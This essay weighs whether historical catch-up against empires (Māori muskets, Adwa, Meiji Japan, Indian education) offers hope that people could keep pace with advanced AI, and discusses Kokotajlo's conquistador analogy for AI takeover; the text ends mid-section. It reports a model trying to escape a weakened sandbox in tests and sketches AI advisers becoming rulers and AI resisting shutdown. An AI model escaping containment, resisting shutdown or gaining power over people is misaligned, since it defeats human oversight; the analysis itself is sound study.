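# Why capability catch-up against empires may not transfer to advanced AI

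## What the comparison between empires and advanced AI claims

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, a handful of empires, most of them European, ruled or threatened much of the world. Many of the peoples they dominated bought or copied the empires' weapons, went to their schools and borrowed their forms of organization, and nearly all of the larger colonies are now independent states. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes compare those conquests with a future in which people face far more capable AI systems, usually as a warning. A more hopeful reader can conclude from the same history that if conquered peoples caught up with empires, perhaps people could catch up with AI.

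The Ngāpuhi, a Māori people in northern New Zealand, are an example of fast catch-up. Keane records in *Musket wars* that they already had some muskets in 1807–8, when they lost a battle to Ngāti Whātua, who fought with traditional weapons. By about 1818 they had significant numbers, and in 1821 their chief Hongi Hika returned from overseas with hundreds more. Over the next six years they defeated five other Māori peoples, including Ngāti Whātua. This happened within about sixty years of James Cook's first landing in 1769, and they went from a few muskets to hundreds in about fourteen years. The musket itself changed little in that time, so a man who learned to shoot in 1807 still knew how to use the current weapon in 1821.

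Suppose a programmer decided in June 2026 to become as good as the newest model from Anthropic, a leading AI company. That model was Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, which exceeded everything the company had released before, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and Anthropic rated it above the June model at coding and multi-step office work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and more than doubled its predecessor's score on a robotics test that Anthropic ran, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). By then, a one-year course begun in June would not have reached its halfway point, and the model the programmer set out to match would be two versions out of date.

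### The argument from precedent

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. Empires held a capability gap over the peoples they ruled or threatened. A capability gap is the difference between what the stronger and the weaker side can do in the tasks that decide who holds power, such as fighting, governing and manufacturing.
2. Some of those peoples narrowed the gap by acquiring what the empires knew, made or did. This narrowing is called catch-up.
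3. Some of them then threw off imperial rule, or avoided falling under it.
4. People who face a capability gap with advanced AI could therefore close it too, and so keep or regain control of their own affairs.

Steps 1 to 3 describe history, but they also include the causal claim that colonies won their freedom because they had caught up. The Ngāpuhi case doesn't support that claim. Ngāpuhi used their muskets against other Māori, and New Zealand became a British colony in 1840 even though many tribes were well armed by then, so a people can acquire an empire's weapons and still lose its self-rule. Historians also disagree about how much the guns explain the wars between the tribes. According to a summary of her work on the New Zealand history website NZHistory, Angela Ballara thinks the wars were about custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets. She and James Belich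 think the potato, which produced a surplus of food, contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket did.

Step 4 is an analogy, and such analogies have known uses and weaknesses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the many attempts to draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. It finds that a comparison can warn people against a mistake, or show that an ambitious step was once thinkable, even if the two cases are not alike. It also reports the objection that a precedent is often a single case, drawn from a historical record that may be biased. The end of the colonial empires supplies dozens of cases rather than one, but both sides were human in all of them.

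### What advanced AI is and how it could take over

In this debate, advanced AI means systems that outperform skilled people at most of the tasks that decide who holds power. Developers build such a system by training a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing its skills line by line. First, a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting huge amounts of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

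Training an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and more computing power has generally produced more capable models. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a trend toward bigger and more expensive systems and the danger that the few parties able to afford them will capture all the value. Once training ends, however, the model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Every copy has the model's full skill from the moment it starts, while each new human gunner or lawyer has to learn the trade from the beginning.

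Whether such a system is dangerous depends partly on its aims. An aligned AI reliably acts on the intentions and interests of the people it serves. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce a misaligned AI by accident, because it rewards behavior that scores well, and a model can score well for reasons its developers did not intend. Mild misalignment already appears in tests. Gangwar reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 without some of its safeguards, tried to get out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in about 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for the previous version. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so these figures don't measure how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use.

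AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain decisive power and people cannot get it back. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* separates active attempts to take over the world from more moderate behavior, such as interfering with a shutdown or with changes to the system's goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the most dangerous AI technology "prepotent". Its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and humanity could not stop the process. Step 4 of the hopeful argument fails by definition for such a system, since nobody can catch up in time with something unstoppable. The argument can only apply to less powerful systems, or to the time before a prepotent one is in use. The useful concept here is the window for resistance, the period in which the weaker side can still reverse the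 stronger side's takeover.

Power could also change hands without an attack. *All Watched Over* points to the temptation to give AI systems more control for economic or military advantage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has largely set its own goals until now, and that a small but growing group of people would let AI systems succeed humanity. Conquest is a poor model for such a handover, although some rulers in colonial history also invited a stronger power in.

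In late 2026 AI can do a good deal of skilled work, but unevenly. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which an AI system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, often 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs, which indicates how hard the task is. The AI system usually finishes much sooner. On November 20 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On November 9 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that its new model had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of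 Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it in a form that a computer can check step by step. AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

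### Four conditions

For the colonial precedent to carry over to AI, four things have to hold.

The capability must be learnable, meaning that a person or society can acquire it by study, practice, purchase or imitation. Muskets easily met this condition. Keane notes that Māori learned tactics for firearms and designed defenses against them. Part of what makes an AI system capable, such as its speed or the number of copies its owner can run, is not knowledge, so a person cannot acquire it by study.

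Catching up also depends on how fast the frontier moves. The frontier is the best capability that anyone has at a given time, and the adoption lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level after the frontier does. A slow learner eventually catches up with a frontier that hardly moves, but if the frontier grows exponentially, a follower with a constant lag never gets closer. According to Faisal, the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower who is always one year behind handles tasks about a tenth as long as the frontier does (2 to the power of 12/3.6 is roughly 10), and the ratio is the same a year later. To catch up, the follower has to shorten the lag, which means improving faster than the leader.

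Learners also need access to teachers or goods. Māori tribes paid for guns with pigs and potatoes, and Keane describes how they had to raise production to afford them. AI is also for sale, and cheaply. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer feeds into Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that come out, though only authorized organizations may use Mythos 5.2. Hongi Hika's muskets stayed in New Zealand whether or not their makers approved, but a customer who rents a model over the internet loses it when the seller or a government cuts the service. Gangwar recalls that government directives have already taken earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market.

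Finally, the learner has to survive with enough freedom to use what it has learned, and conquest can prevent this. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on historical parallels for the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), recounts how British settlers in Australia seized land and devastated the Aboriginal population. Peoples who regained self-rule had survived conquest in sufficient numbers and with enough freedom to organize. Nothing guarantees that a misaligned AI would leave people in that position.

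### How conquest became a comparison for AI

The fear behind the comparison is that machines might displace humankind as the dominant intelligent species. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces this fear back about 150 years. The conquistadors entered the discussion as an answer to doubts about whether an AI that starts with few resources could take over a world full of people. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that small European forces had done something similar with only a modest advantage. He credits the basic idea to an earlier online comment and grants that his cases prove nothing about AI.

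Most of the writing since then has kept to his question of how a small or distant power managed to win, and seldom discusses how conquered peoples regained their freedom. Kokotajlo mentions the revolt of Manco Inca, but as an episode on the way to complete Spanish control. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes the division of Africa among the European powers as a case of strong actors treating weak societies as raw material, and introduces its conquest examples by claiming that, in general, the stronger party locks in a system the weaker one cannot undo. Yet most of the African colonies were independent by the end of the 1960s, less than a century after that division. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* takes the weaker side's perspective, through a novel about the Aztecs, but it describes the problem the emperor Moctezuma faced before the conquest.

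*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a non-colonial precedent, the military coup in Chile on September 11, 1973, as an example of an established order that lost control quickly, in a way that was hard to prevent and hard to reverse. Chile returned to elected government about seventeen years later, in 1990, and reversal took much longer in most colonies. It is disputed whether a loss of control to AI could be reversed on a comparable timescale.

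A separate body of work, under names such as "AI colonialism" and "decolonial AI", also links AI with empire, but it concerns what companies and states do to people using AI. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* compares the colonial seizure of land and labor with the industry's demand for data and low-paid workers, often in poorer countries, while granting that the industry does not repeat the violence. Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022) presents similar concerns through the work of the scholar Sabelo Mhlambi. In these accounts the stronger side is human, and the remedies are those that people use against other people, such as organizing workers or taking back control of a community's data. The argument from precedent instead concerns an AI system that holds power in its own right. The two discussions overlap in E-International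 Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors*, which is about digital colonialism but retells Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who loses control of the broom he has enchanted.

### Three views and four questions

Readers of the colonial record can reach three different views about AI. The hopeful view is that the capability gap with AI is larger than the old ones but can be remedied in the same ways, through study, trade and organization. The skeptical view is that the precedent fails because AI improves too fast for human learners and because people cannot learn from it as they learned gunnery or law. The third view is that people do not have to match AI unaided. An AI-assisted human, meaning a person who works with AI tools but makes the decisions, might keep pace by using the technology that created the gap. This plan risks deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability because a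 tool does the work.

Four questions divide these views. The first is how fast the leader improved and followers learned under the empires, and how fast they do so now. The second is whether people can learn what AI systems know or can only make use of it. The third is whether AI that people trust can check the work of more capable AI, which is the aim of scalable oversight. The plan to keep pace by using AI depends above all on this. The fourth is whether catching up is what ended colonial rule at all. If empires withdrew mainly because war had exhausted them or they could no longer afford to stay, then a people could become free without matching the stronger side.

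## The view that conquered peoples caught up, so a capability gap can close

The hopeful view is based on a long record of peoples who learned to do what their conquerors did. How much they learned varied, and their catch-up can be divided into three levels. At the lowest level, a people can use the stronger side's weapon. At the middle level, it has the skill and organization to keep the weapon in service as well, which takes repairs, spare parts and ammunition. At the highest level, it can make the weapon and organize an army or a state around it. Many peoples reached the lowest level in the nineteenth century, but very few outside Europe and its settler colonies reached the highest. Japan is the clearest example of one that did.

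### Using the weapon

Learning to use firearms sometimes took generations. Firearms reached Ethiopia in large numbers in the sixteenth century, and for a long time foreigners did much of the shooting. United Nations University's *Firearms in Rural and Traditional Ethiopia and Human Rights* describes Arab gunners who defended a mountain fortress against an invading emir in the first half of that century, and Turkish musketeers who were still serving the emperor in 1693. But Ethiopians did learn to use firearms, and Emperor Susenyos, who reigned from 1607 to 1632, had reportedly practiced with muskets during his military training as a youth.

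Some nineteenth-century followers were much quicker. Samori Touré ruled an empire in what is now Guinea, Mali and Ivory Coast, and resisted the French until they captured him in 1898. Étienne Péroz, a French officer, wrote that Samori's men had no real chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces. In the campaign of 1891–92 he came under accurate fire from them at 700 yards, according to Legassick's *Firearms, Horses and Samorian Army Organization 1870–1898* (1966). Better rifles account for a good part of the change. Training does too, because some of Samori's soldiers had served with the French. One of them, Koruba Mussa, joined the French cavalry in 1891 and then slipped back to Samori's side. In 1892 he stopped a French cavalry charge by calling out to it from Samori's line.

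Māori went beyond copying Europeans by adapting their own forts to muskets and cannon. Before European contact, these forts, called pā, had ditches and palisades suited to hand-to-hand fighting. As muskets spread, Māori added trenches to fire from, and once they faced British cannon, they dug roofed shelters as well. At Gate Pā in April 1864, about 230 defenders survived a heavy bombardment in such shelters, then drove back an assault from a British force of about 1,700, killing or wounding more than 100.

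Catching up led to devastating wars among Māori. Hongi Hika's raiders brought captives home and made them prepare flax, which was traded for more muskets, so other tribes had to arm or risk destruction. By a common estimate, some thirty years of fighting killed around 20,000 people in a population of perhaps 100,000. In 1835 two tribes took the new weapons to the Chatham Islands, where they killed or enslaved the Moriori, a people who had given up war. So muskets narrowed the gap between Māori and Europeans but opened wide gaps between Māori tribes. Despite Māori victories like Gate Pā, the Crown confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land after the wars of the 1860s.

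### Keeping it working

In much of Central Africa, people chose guns that they could repair. *Guns in African History* (Stapleton, 2018) reviews a book by the historian Giacomo Macola, who argues that the Kaonde and Luvale, in what is now western Zambia, prized muzzle-loading muskets, which Europeans considered obsolete, because local smiths could mend their soft iron. Flintlocks also needed only flint, which was easy to find, while newer muskets needed percussion caps, small factory-made explosive capsules that were often scarce.

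The smiths could be very good. In the 1850s the Hungarian trader László Magyar gave a Chokwe blacksmith a musket without a lock (the firing mechanism) and lent him a French one to copy. A few days later the smith returned the musket in working order, with the French maker's name carefully engraved on the new lock. East Africa had similar craftsmen. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak 2025) reports that by the 1880s every larger village of the Zigua, in what is now northeastern Tanzania, had a blacksmith who could make parts for a simple gun. People who chose such guns gave up range and speed of fire for a weapon they could maintain themselves. That was a sensible choice against neighbors with spears but a poor one against European troops, who went from muskets to magazine rifles within about half a century.

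Ethiopia took the opposite course and acquired modern rifles in bulk. Many were Remington Rolling Blocks, American single-shot rifles that loaded at the rear of the barrel and so fired much faster than muskets. The figure that writers often cite for these purchases is easy to misread because it also covers Egypt and Sudan. Dunn, in *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa*, finds that over 250,000 Rolling Blocks entered this wider region between 1869 and 1900, and estimates that Egypt alone bought slightly under a quarter of a million.

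Ethiopia captured its first large stock from the Egyptians. Emperor Yohannes IV destroyed two of their armies in 1875 and 1876 and took almost 20,000 Remington rifles. Italy then armed Yohannes's rival Menelik, hoping to weaken the emperor, and began with 5,000 rifles under an 1881 agreement. *Firearms and Princely Power in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth Century* (Caulk, 1972) cites an incomplete Italian tally of the weapons Italy had helped Menelik obtain: more than 14,000 muzzle-loaders, as many Remingtons, and 5,800 other rifles and carbines. Italian officials drew up the list in February 1896, when Menelik was emperor and already at war with Italy.

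By then Menelik had other suppliers, including Russia, which wanted to help a fellow Orthodox country, and France, which wanted to hold back Italian expansion, according to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*. The military history website Weapons and Warfare reports an estimate that his army may have had up to 100,000 breech-loading rifles. On March 1, 1896, at Adwa, it routed an Italian army of about 17,000, and in October Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence.

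Adwa is probably the best single case for the hopeful view. Facing conquest, Ethiopia acquired rifles of the same class as Italy's, partly from Italy itself, and kept its independence. Its victory also depended on numbers. Menelik had perhaps five times as many soldiers as the Italians, and the rifles brought the two sides close enough in firepower for that advantage to matter.

### Making it, and building a state around it

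Several rulers tried to make their own weapons. Emperor Tewodros of Ethiopia, who reigned from 1855 to 1868, forced European missionaries to cast cannon and teach Ethiopians to do the same. Samori's effort was larger. *Technological Resistance* (Harvey, 2020) reports that Samori employed more than 400 blacksmiths, who repaired old guns and copied the French army's Gras rifle, and that he sent gunsmiths to study at the French armory in Saint-Louis, Senegal.

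It is less clear how much this added to his strength. Sea Lion Press, a publisher of alternate history and not the best authority, puts the output at about twelve guns a week. At that rate, the workshops would have made around 600 a year and needed about fifty years to equip the 30,000 or more men that Harvey gives Samori in the late 1880s. Most of the new weapons were imported. Legassick dates the army's change from muskets to breech-loaders and repeating rifles to the year from mid-1891 to mid-1892, and credits Samori's direct dealings with traders in Freetown, in British Sierra Leone. Samori also traded captives for weapons, and a French account gives the price of a repeating rifle in captives.

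Egypt had started earlier and got further. Muhammad Ali, who governed it from 1805 to 1848, bought muskets left over from the Napoleonic Wars, sent students to learn Western gunmaking, and opened armories. Dunn writes that by 1837 the Cairo armory could finish 4,000 muskets a month, though not very good ones. Muhammad Ali's grandson Ismail bought cartridge factories along with his Remington rifles. When Britain invaded in 1882, the Cairo plant had 2,000 people working around the clock and made up to 60,000 rounds a day.

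Egypt still lost, and Britain then dominated it for decades. Egyptian soldiers had hardly ever practiced shooting. Dunn describes a section that fired 190 rounds at a target fifty yards away and hit it five times. The army had also suffered a string of earlier defeats, which he blames more on poor generals than on poor weapons, and by 1876 Ismail was behind on his payments to Remington. Catching up further in manufacturing did not by itself make a country safe, since Egypt lost despite having factories and Ethiopia won with captured and imported rifles.

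Japan succeeded at every level. In 1853 the United States sent warships to press it to open its ports, and treaties signed in 1858 took away its control over tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens in Japan. In 1868 reformers seized power in the name of the young Meiji emperor. They abolished the feudal domains in 1871, decreed universal elementary schooling in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. They also hired foreign engineers, teachers and officers, and replaced them with Japanese as soon as they could.

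In 1880 the Japanese army adopted a rifle designed by one of its officers, Murata Tsuneyoshi. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The foreign consular courts in Japan closed in 1899, and Japan regained full control over its tariffs in 1911, 58 years after the American ships appeared. Japan had still not caught up in everything when it defeated Russia. Its flagship in that war came from a British shipyard, and it launched its first large home-built battleship only in 1906.

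Japan is the fullest case of catch-up on record, and it shows that an entire society can close a very large gap in about two generations. It is also the case least like colonial rule, because Japan was never a colony. Its government could tax, conscript, and choose which foreigners to hire and dismiss. Few colonized peoples could do any of that. For AI, Japan's experience is therefore relevant to the time before a takeover, when people still run their own institutions and can decide how to respond. It gives much less reason for hope to people who have already lost control. Japan's success also didn't benefit its weaker neighbors. It took Taiwan as a colony in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

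### The objection from ammunition

The first serious objection to the hopeful view is that people who can fire a gun but cannot make ammunition depend on whoever sells it to them. The evidence for this is strong. Reid argues in *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'* that African rulers transformed military organization in the nineteenth century, but that the new ways of fighting usually relied on imported guns and ammunition.

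The Yeke state, in what is now the south of the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a good example. It grew powerful from the 1850s by using firearms to trade in slaves and ivory, but it never learned to make gunpowder. When the Sanga, whom it had preyed on, rebelled and blocked its gunpowder deliveries, Yeke power crumbled. It recovered only when Belgian colonizers arrived and armed the Yeke as auxiliaries, as Stapleton explains in a review of Macola's book.

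Stronger powers deliberately exploited this weakness. The Sultanate of Zanzibar, which controlled the East African coast, tried to keep gunpowder from non-Muslims inland. Pawełczak finds that it succeeded well enough that people in the Usambara mountains considered powder the best loot of war. The European powers restricted the sale of modern firearms across much of Africa in the Brussels Act of 1890, but left the flintlock trade largely open. Traders often ignored the rule, but after 1892 the French advance partly cut Samori off from his suppliers, and he spent much of his last five years of war searching for new ones. After Britain conquered Sudan in 1898, it tried to stop all new supplies of cartridge cases, lead, powder and primers. Sudanese riflemen reloaded old cases with match heads, or wrapped British cartridges in leather to fit a wider barrel. According to a British official, this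 improvised ammunition was very unlikely to hit anyone at over 150 yards.

Defenders of the hopeful view can answer with the example of Ethiopia. A buyer with several rival suppliers is hard to cut off, and Menelik kept buying from France and Russia after Italy turned against him. Rifles also last, and Sudanese Remingtons were still in use in the 1930s. This explains how a people that depends on foreign arms can win a war, but not how it stays caught up. According to Caulk, Ethiopia never built a European-style army after rearming, and the only arms works it opened in Menelik's time were a cartridge factory and a powder mill. When Italy invaded again in 1935, with aircraft and poison gas, thousands of Ethiopia's soldiers still carried Remingtons, and Italy occupied the country for five years.

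With AI, the supplier could have even more control. People who rent a model depend on its supplier, as the Yeke did. Those who keep a copy on their own machines are better off, like the Sudanese with their captured rifles, but they still depend on others for new chips and better models.

### Schooling and self-rule

Colonial governments tried to keep good weapons away from the people they ruled. In Nigeria in the late 1940s and early 1950s, Britain stopped regulating old-fashioned muskets but tightened the rules on precision firearms for educated Nigerians, who were leading the calls for independence, according to another book that Stapleton reviews. Education was harder to withhold, because a few thousand Europeans could not govern tens or hundreds of millions of people without educated local clerks, interpreters and junior officials. Local staff also cost far less than Europeans.

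India is a long-running example of this. In February 1835 Thomas Babington Macaulay, a member of the council that governed British India, wrote a minute urging the government to spend its education money on teaching in English instead of Sanskrit and Arabic. He admitted that the government could not educate everyone and proposed training a class of interpreters between the British and the millions they governed. The governor-general adopted the policy that March. Universities opened in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in 1857, but schooling reached few people, and in 1911 only about 6 percent of Indians could read and write in any language.

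Indians' progress into senior posts was also slow. The Indian Civil Service, with about a thousand officials, ran the districts and filled most of the top administrative jobs. It began choosing recruits by open examination in 1855, but held the examination in London, which kept most Indians out. Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to pass in 1863, 28 years after Macaulay's minute. Around 1910, roughly 60 of the service's more than 1,100 members were Indian, about 5 percent. From 1922 candidates could also sit the examination in India, and by 1947 Indians made up slightly more than half of the 980 officers.

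Long before that, graduates had used their education against the government. Surendranath Banerjea passed the examination in 1869, lost his post in 1874 over an irregularity in a court case, then founded a political association and edited a newspaper. Dadabhai Naoroji, a former professor of mathematics, used British statistics to argue that British rule drained India of wealth, and won a seat in the British Parliament in 1892. In 1878 the government gave itself the power to seize the presses of Indian-language newspapers, and the *Amrita Bazar Patrika* escaped the law by switching to English.

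The Indian National Congress first met in 1885 with 72 delegates, many of them lawyers and journalists, and for years did little more than pass resolutions and send petitions. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi, a London-trained barrister, gave it cheap membership and a network of local committees, which made it a mass party. It won elections and formed governments in most provinces in 1937. India became independent in August 1947, 112 years after the minute and 62 years after the Congress first met.

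This record supports the hopeful view because conquered peoples could learn law, journalism and party organization, and these skills, unlike ammunition, did not run out when the supplier grew hostile. But their usefulness also depended on how the rulers behaved. A lawyer can only win in court if the government obeys the court at least some of the time, and British governments in India did so unevenly. They jailed Congress leaders repeatedly, and in 1919 troops at Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd and killed hundreds. Under a misaligned AI that had taken power, people might have no courts to appeal to and no equivalent of the British voters whom Indian writers could embarrass.

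In the Belgian Congo, by contrast, the government left schooling mostly to Christian missions, which taught many children to read but gave few of them much further education, because colonial officials wanted clerks and skilled workers and distrusted an educated elite. The first university opened only in 1954. At independence on June 30, 1960, the country had fewer than 30 university graduates in a population of about 14 million. Its army had no Congolese officers, and Belgians held almost all of the several thousand senior posts in the administration.

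Yet the Congo became independent only eighteen months after riots in its capital shook Belgian rule. Patrice Lumumba, its first prime minister, was a former postal clerk with a mission education. A colony could therefore win independence without anything like India's class of graduates, which weakens the claim that schooling made colonies free.

The lack of trained people did seem to matter after independence. Within a week the army mutinied against its Belgian officers, and within two weeks Belgian troops had intervened and the mining province of Katanga had declared its secession. Foreign interference and the wealth of the mines also did much of the damage. Still, the comparison suggests that education helped people govern themselves more than it helped them win independence.

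### The lesson for AI

Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* (2026) comes closest to drawing a set of instructions from this history. She compares the Mexica (usually called Aztecs), Māori and Aboriginal Australians, and asks what helps a people that meets a stronger power. She mentions AI only in passing and says it differs from colonization in many important ways, so she mostly leaves readers to apply the comparison to AI.

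Zabel advises a weaker people to adopt as much of the stronger side's technology as possible, quickly, and to coordinate well. They should also let the other side know how much a fight would hurt it, preferably without violence that might bring reprisals. She particularly stresses studying the opponent's language, form of government, internal factions and the objects it makes. Someone who holds the hopeful view could apply this advice to AI fairly directly, by arguing that people should learn to use AI early and widely, governments should agree on common limits, and researchers should test AI systems and study how they work internally. All of this can start while people are still in charge, as the Japanese reformers were.

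Zabel judges that Māori fared noticeably better than Aboriginal Australians. They lost most of their land but kept more of it than Aboriginal Australians did, and they had a treaty that recognized some of their rights. She credits this partly to their muskets, forts and larger forces, and to leaders with whom the British could negotiate. But Britain also settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when British treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment at home. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the muskets contributed.

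Zabel's Mexican case is less encouraging. The Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, sided with the Spanish and received privileges such as exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. A commenter on the essay called a quick alliance a fairly robust strategy. Zabel replied that this strategy looks more obvious now than it did then, because the Mexica could not easily tell what the Spanish wanted. Even with centuries of hindsight, she finds it very hard to say what the Mexica should have done.

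Most of her advice also takes time to follow. About seventy years passed between Cook's first landing in New Zealand and British annexation, and for much of that time Māori could buy guns from traders, whalers and missionaries. The British began settling Australia only eighteen years after Cook landed there and had little interest in trade, so Aboriginal people had far less chance to acquire anything before they began to lose their land.

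## The view that a gap with advanced AI would not close

The Aztecs had far less time to learn than Māori did, with only twenty-eight months between the arrival of Hernán Cortés and the fall of the Aztec capital. People who doubt that humans could catch up with advanced AI start from cases like this. They add that AI systems have some advantages nobody can learn, and some of them think people would lose out even if AI improved gradually and its first versions were benevolent.

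### Three small armies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, based his argument on three expeditions. In April 1519 Cortés reached Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. When the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace to get close to the emperor, then ambushed the emperor's retinue, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months.

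The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese. From 1506 he tried to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he completed this plan by 1513.

None of these forces had overwhelming technology. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors fought mostly with swords and that their guns took about two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did.

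Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that they would have taken Mexico, and guesses that they would have lacked experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas seem to have known nothing of the Aztecs' fate. If he is right, a people that copies the invader's weapons has copied only part of the advantage. Still, people can acquire experience too, if they survive long enough. The conquests therefore show how little time a weaker side may get, but not whether the gap would eventually have closed.

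Kokotajlo argues in the talk that conquerors never face everyone at once. They win one fight, gain allies from it and use those allies in the next, and people join them partly because they expect others to join. He is answering a common reason for not worrying about AI takeover, which is that a new AI system would start in a laboratory with very little money or equipment, so it would seem to need almost magical technology to overpower the rest of the world combined. In the AI version he sketches, some people take advice from AI systems and defeat the people who don't. By the end of the conflict, the AI advisers are the real rulers, and the humans who obey them put down those who resist.

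### What the historical objections change

One objection is that the Spanish did not conquer Mexico alone. By Kokotajlo's own figures, they made up about 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan. A commenter on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall, adds that native peoples were rivals who looked for allies against the strongest local power. On this reading, the war of 1521 was largely a revolt of the Aztecs' neighbors, with Spanish help. Kokotajlo can accept this, because winning local allies is the method he describes. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

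Disease is a harder objection for Kokotajlo to answer. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and within months killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor under whom the Aztecs had driven the Spanish out of their capital. An epidemic had probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose death led to the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories.

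Kokotajlo defends his original claim by arguing that Cortés had controlled the Aztec capital through its captive emperor for months before smallpox came, and that the disease killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He also points out that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso captured harbors, with better ships than his opponents had, and never tried to rule an inland empire. The two conquests that most resemble the takeover of a whole society both involved an epidemic, so Kokotajlo would have done better to keep the caveat. Keeping it may not weaken his argument much, because a world in which AI was quickly changing work and war could also count as disrupted.

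His choice of cases is also open to question. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thought some attempts to conquer India had probably failed too. Three successes show that a small force can win, which is all he claims, but they don't show how likely that is.

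### When the window closes

Historians also object that Spanish control came slowly. The Spanish left many local rulers in place, relied on existing tribute systems, and took a very long time to establish direct rule. The same commenter says the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

Kokotajlo replies that the weaker side has a limited window for resistance. He argues that the critical moment is when it loses any realistic chance of driving the stronger side out, even if the worst harm comes a century later. He imagines someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears about strangers from across the sea and wonders whether there will be time to study them, adopt their weapons and unite the region's quarreling states. For AI, he thinks decades would be a decent amount of time. If the window lasted only a year, people would have to prepare in advance.

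Kokotajlo later wrote about an "AI-induced point of no return", which he expects to arrive before AI speeds up world economic growth. If he is right, anyone waiting for the growth figures to jump would notice it only after it had passed.

The idea is weakened by the difficulty of saying when a window closed, even centuries later. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cusco in 1536, and his forces wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Peru's window was therefore probably still open four years after Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo also concedes that the Spanish may have stayed because too few people wanted them gone.

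Mexico became independent in 1821, but people of Spanish descent dominated the new state, and nobody restored the Aztec one. The people defeated in 1521 had lost their chance to catch up. That answer doesn't work for India or Ghana, where the people Britain had ruled took over the government. They either never lost that chance or regained it, so a defender of the skeptical view needs a reason to think that AI would be more like Mexico.

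### Advantages that nobody can teach

The reason usually given is that the empires' advantage was different in kind from the one advanced AI would have. A colonial officer knew gunnery, law and bookkeeping, and belonged to institutions that put this knowledge to use. All of it depended on ordinary human brains, so an Indian or Congolese child could learn everything the officer knew, given a school and enough years.

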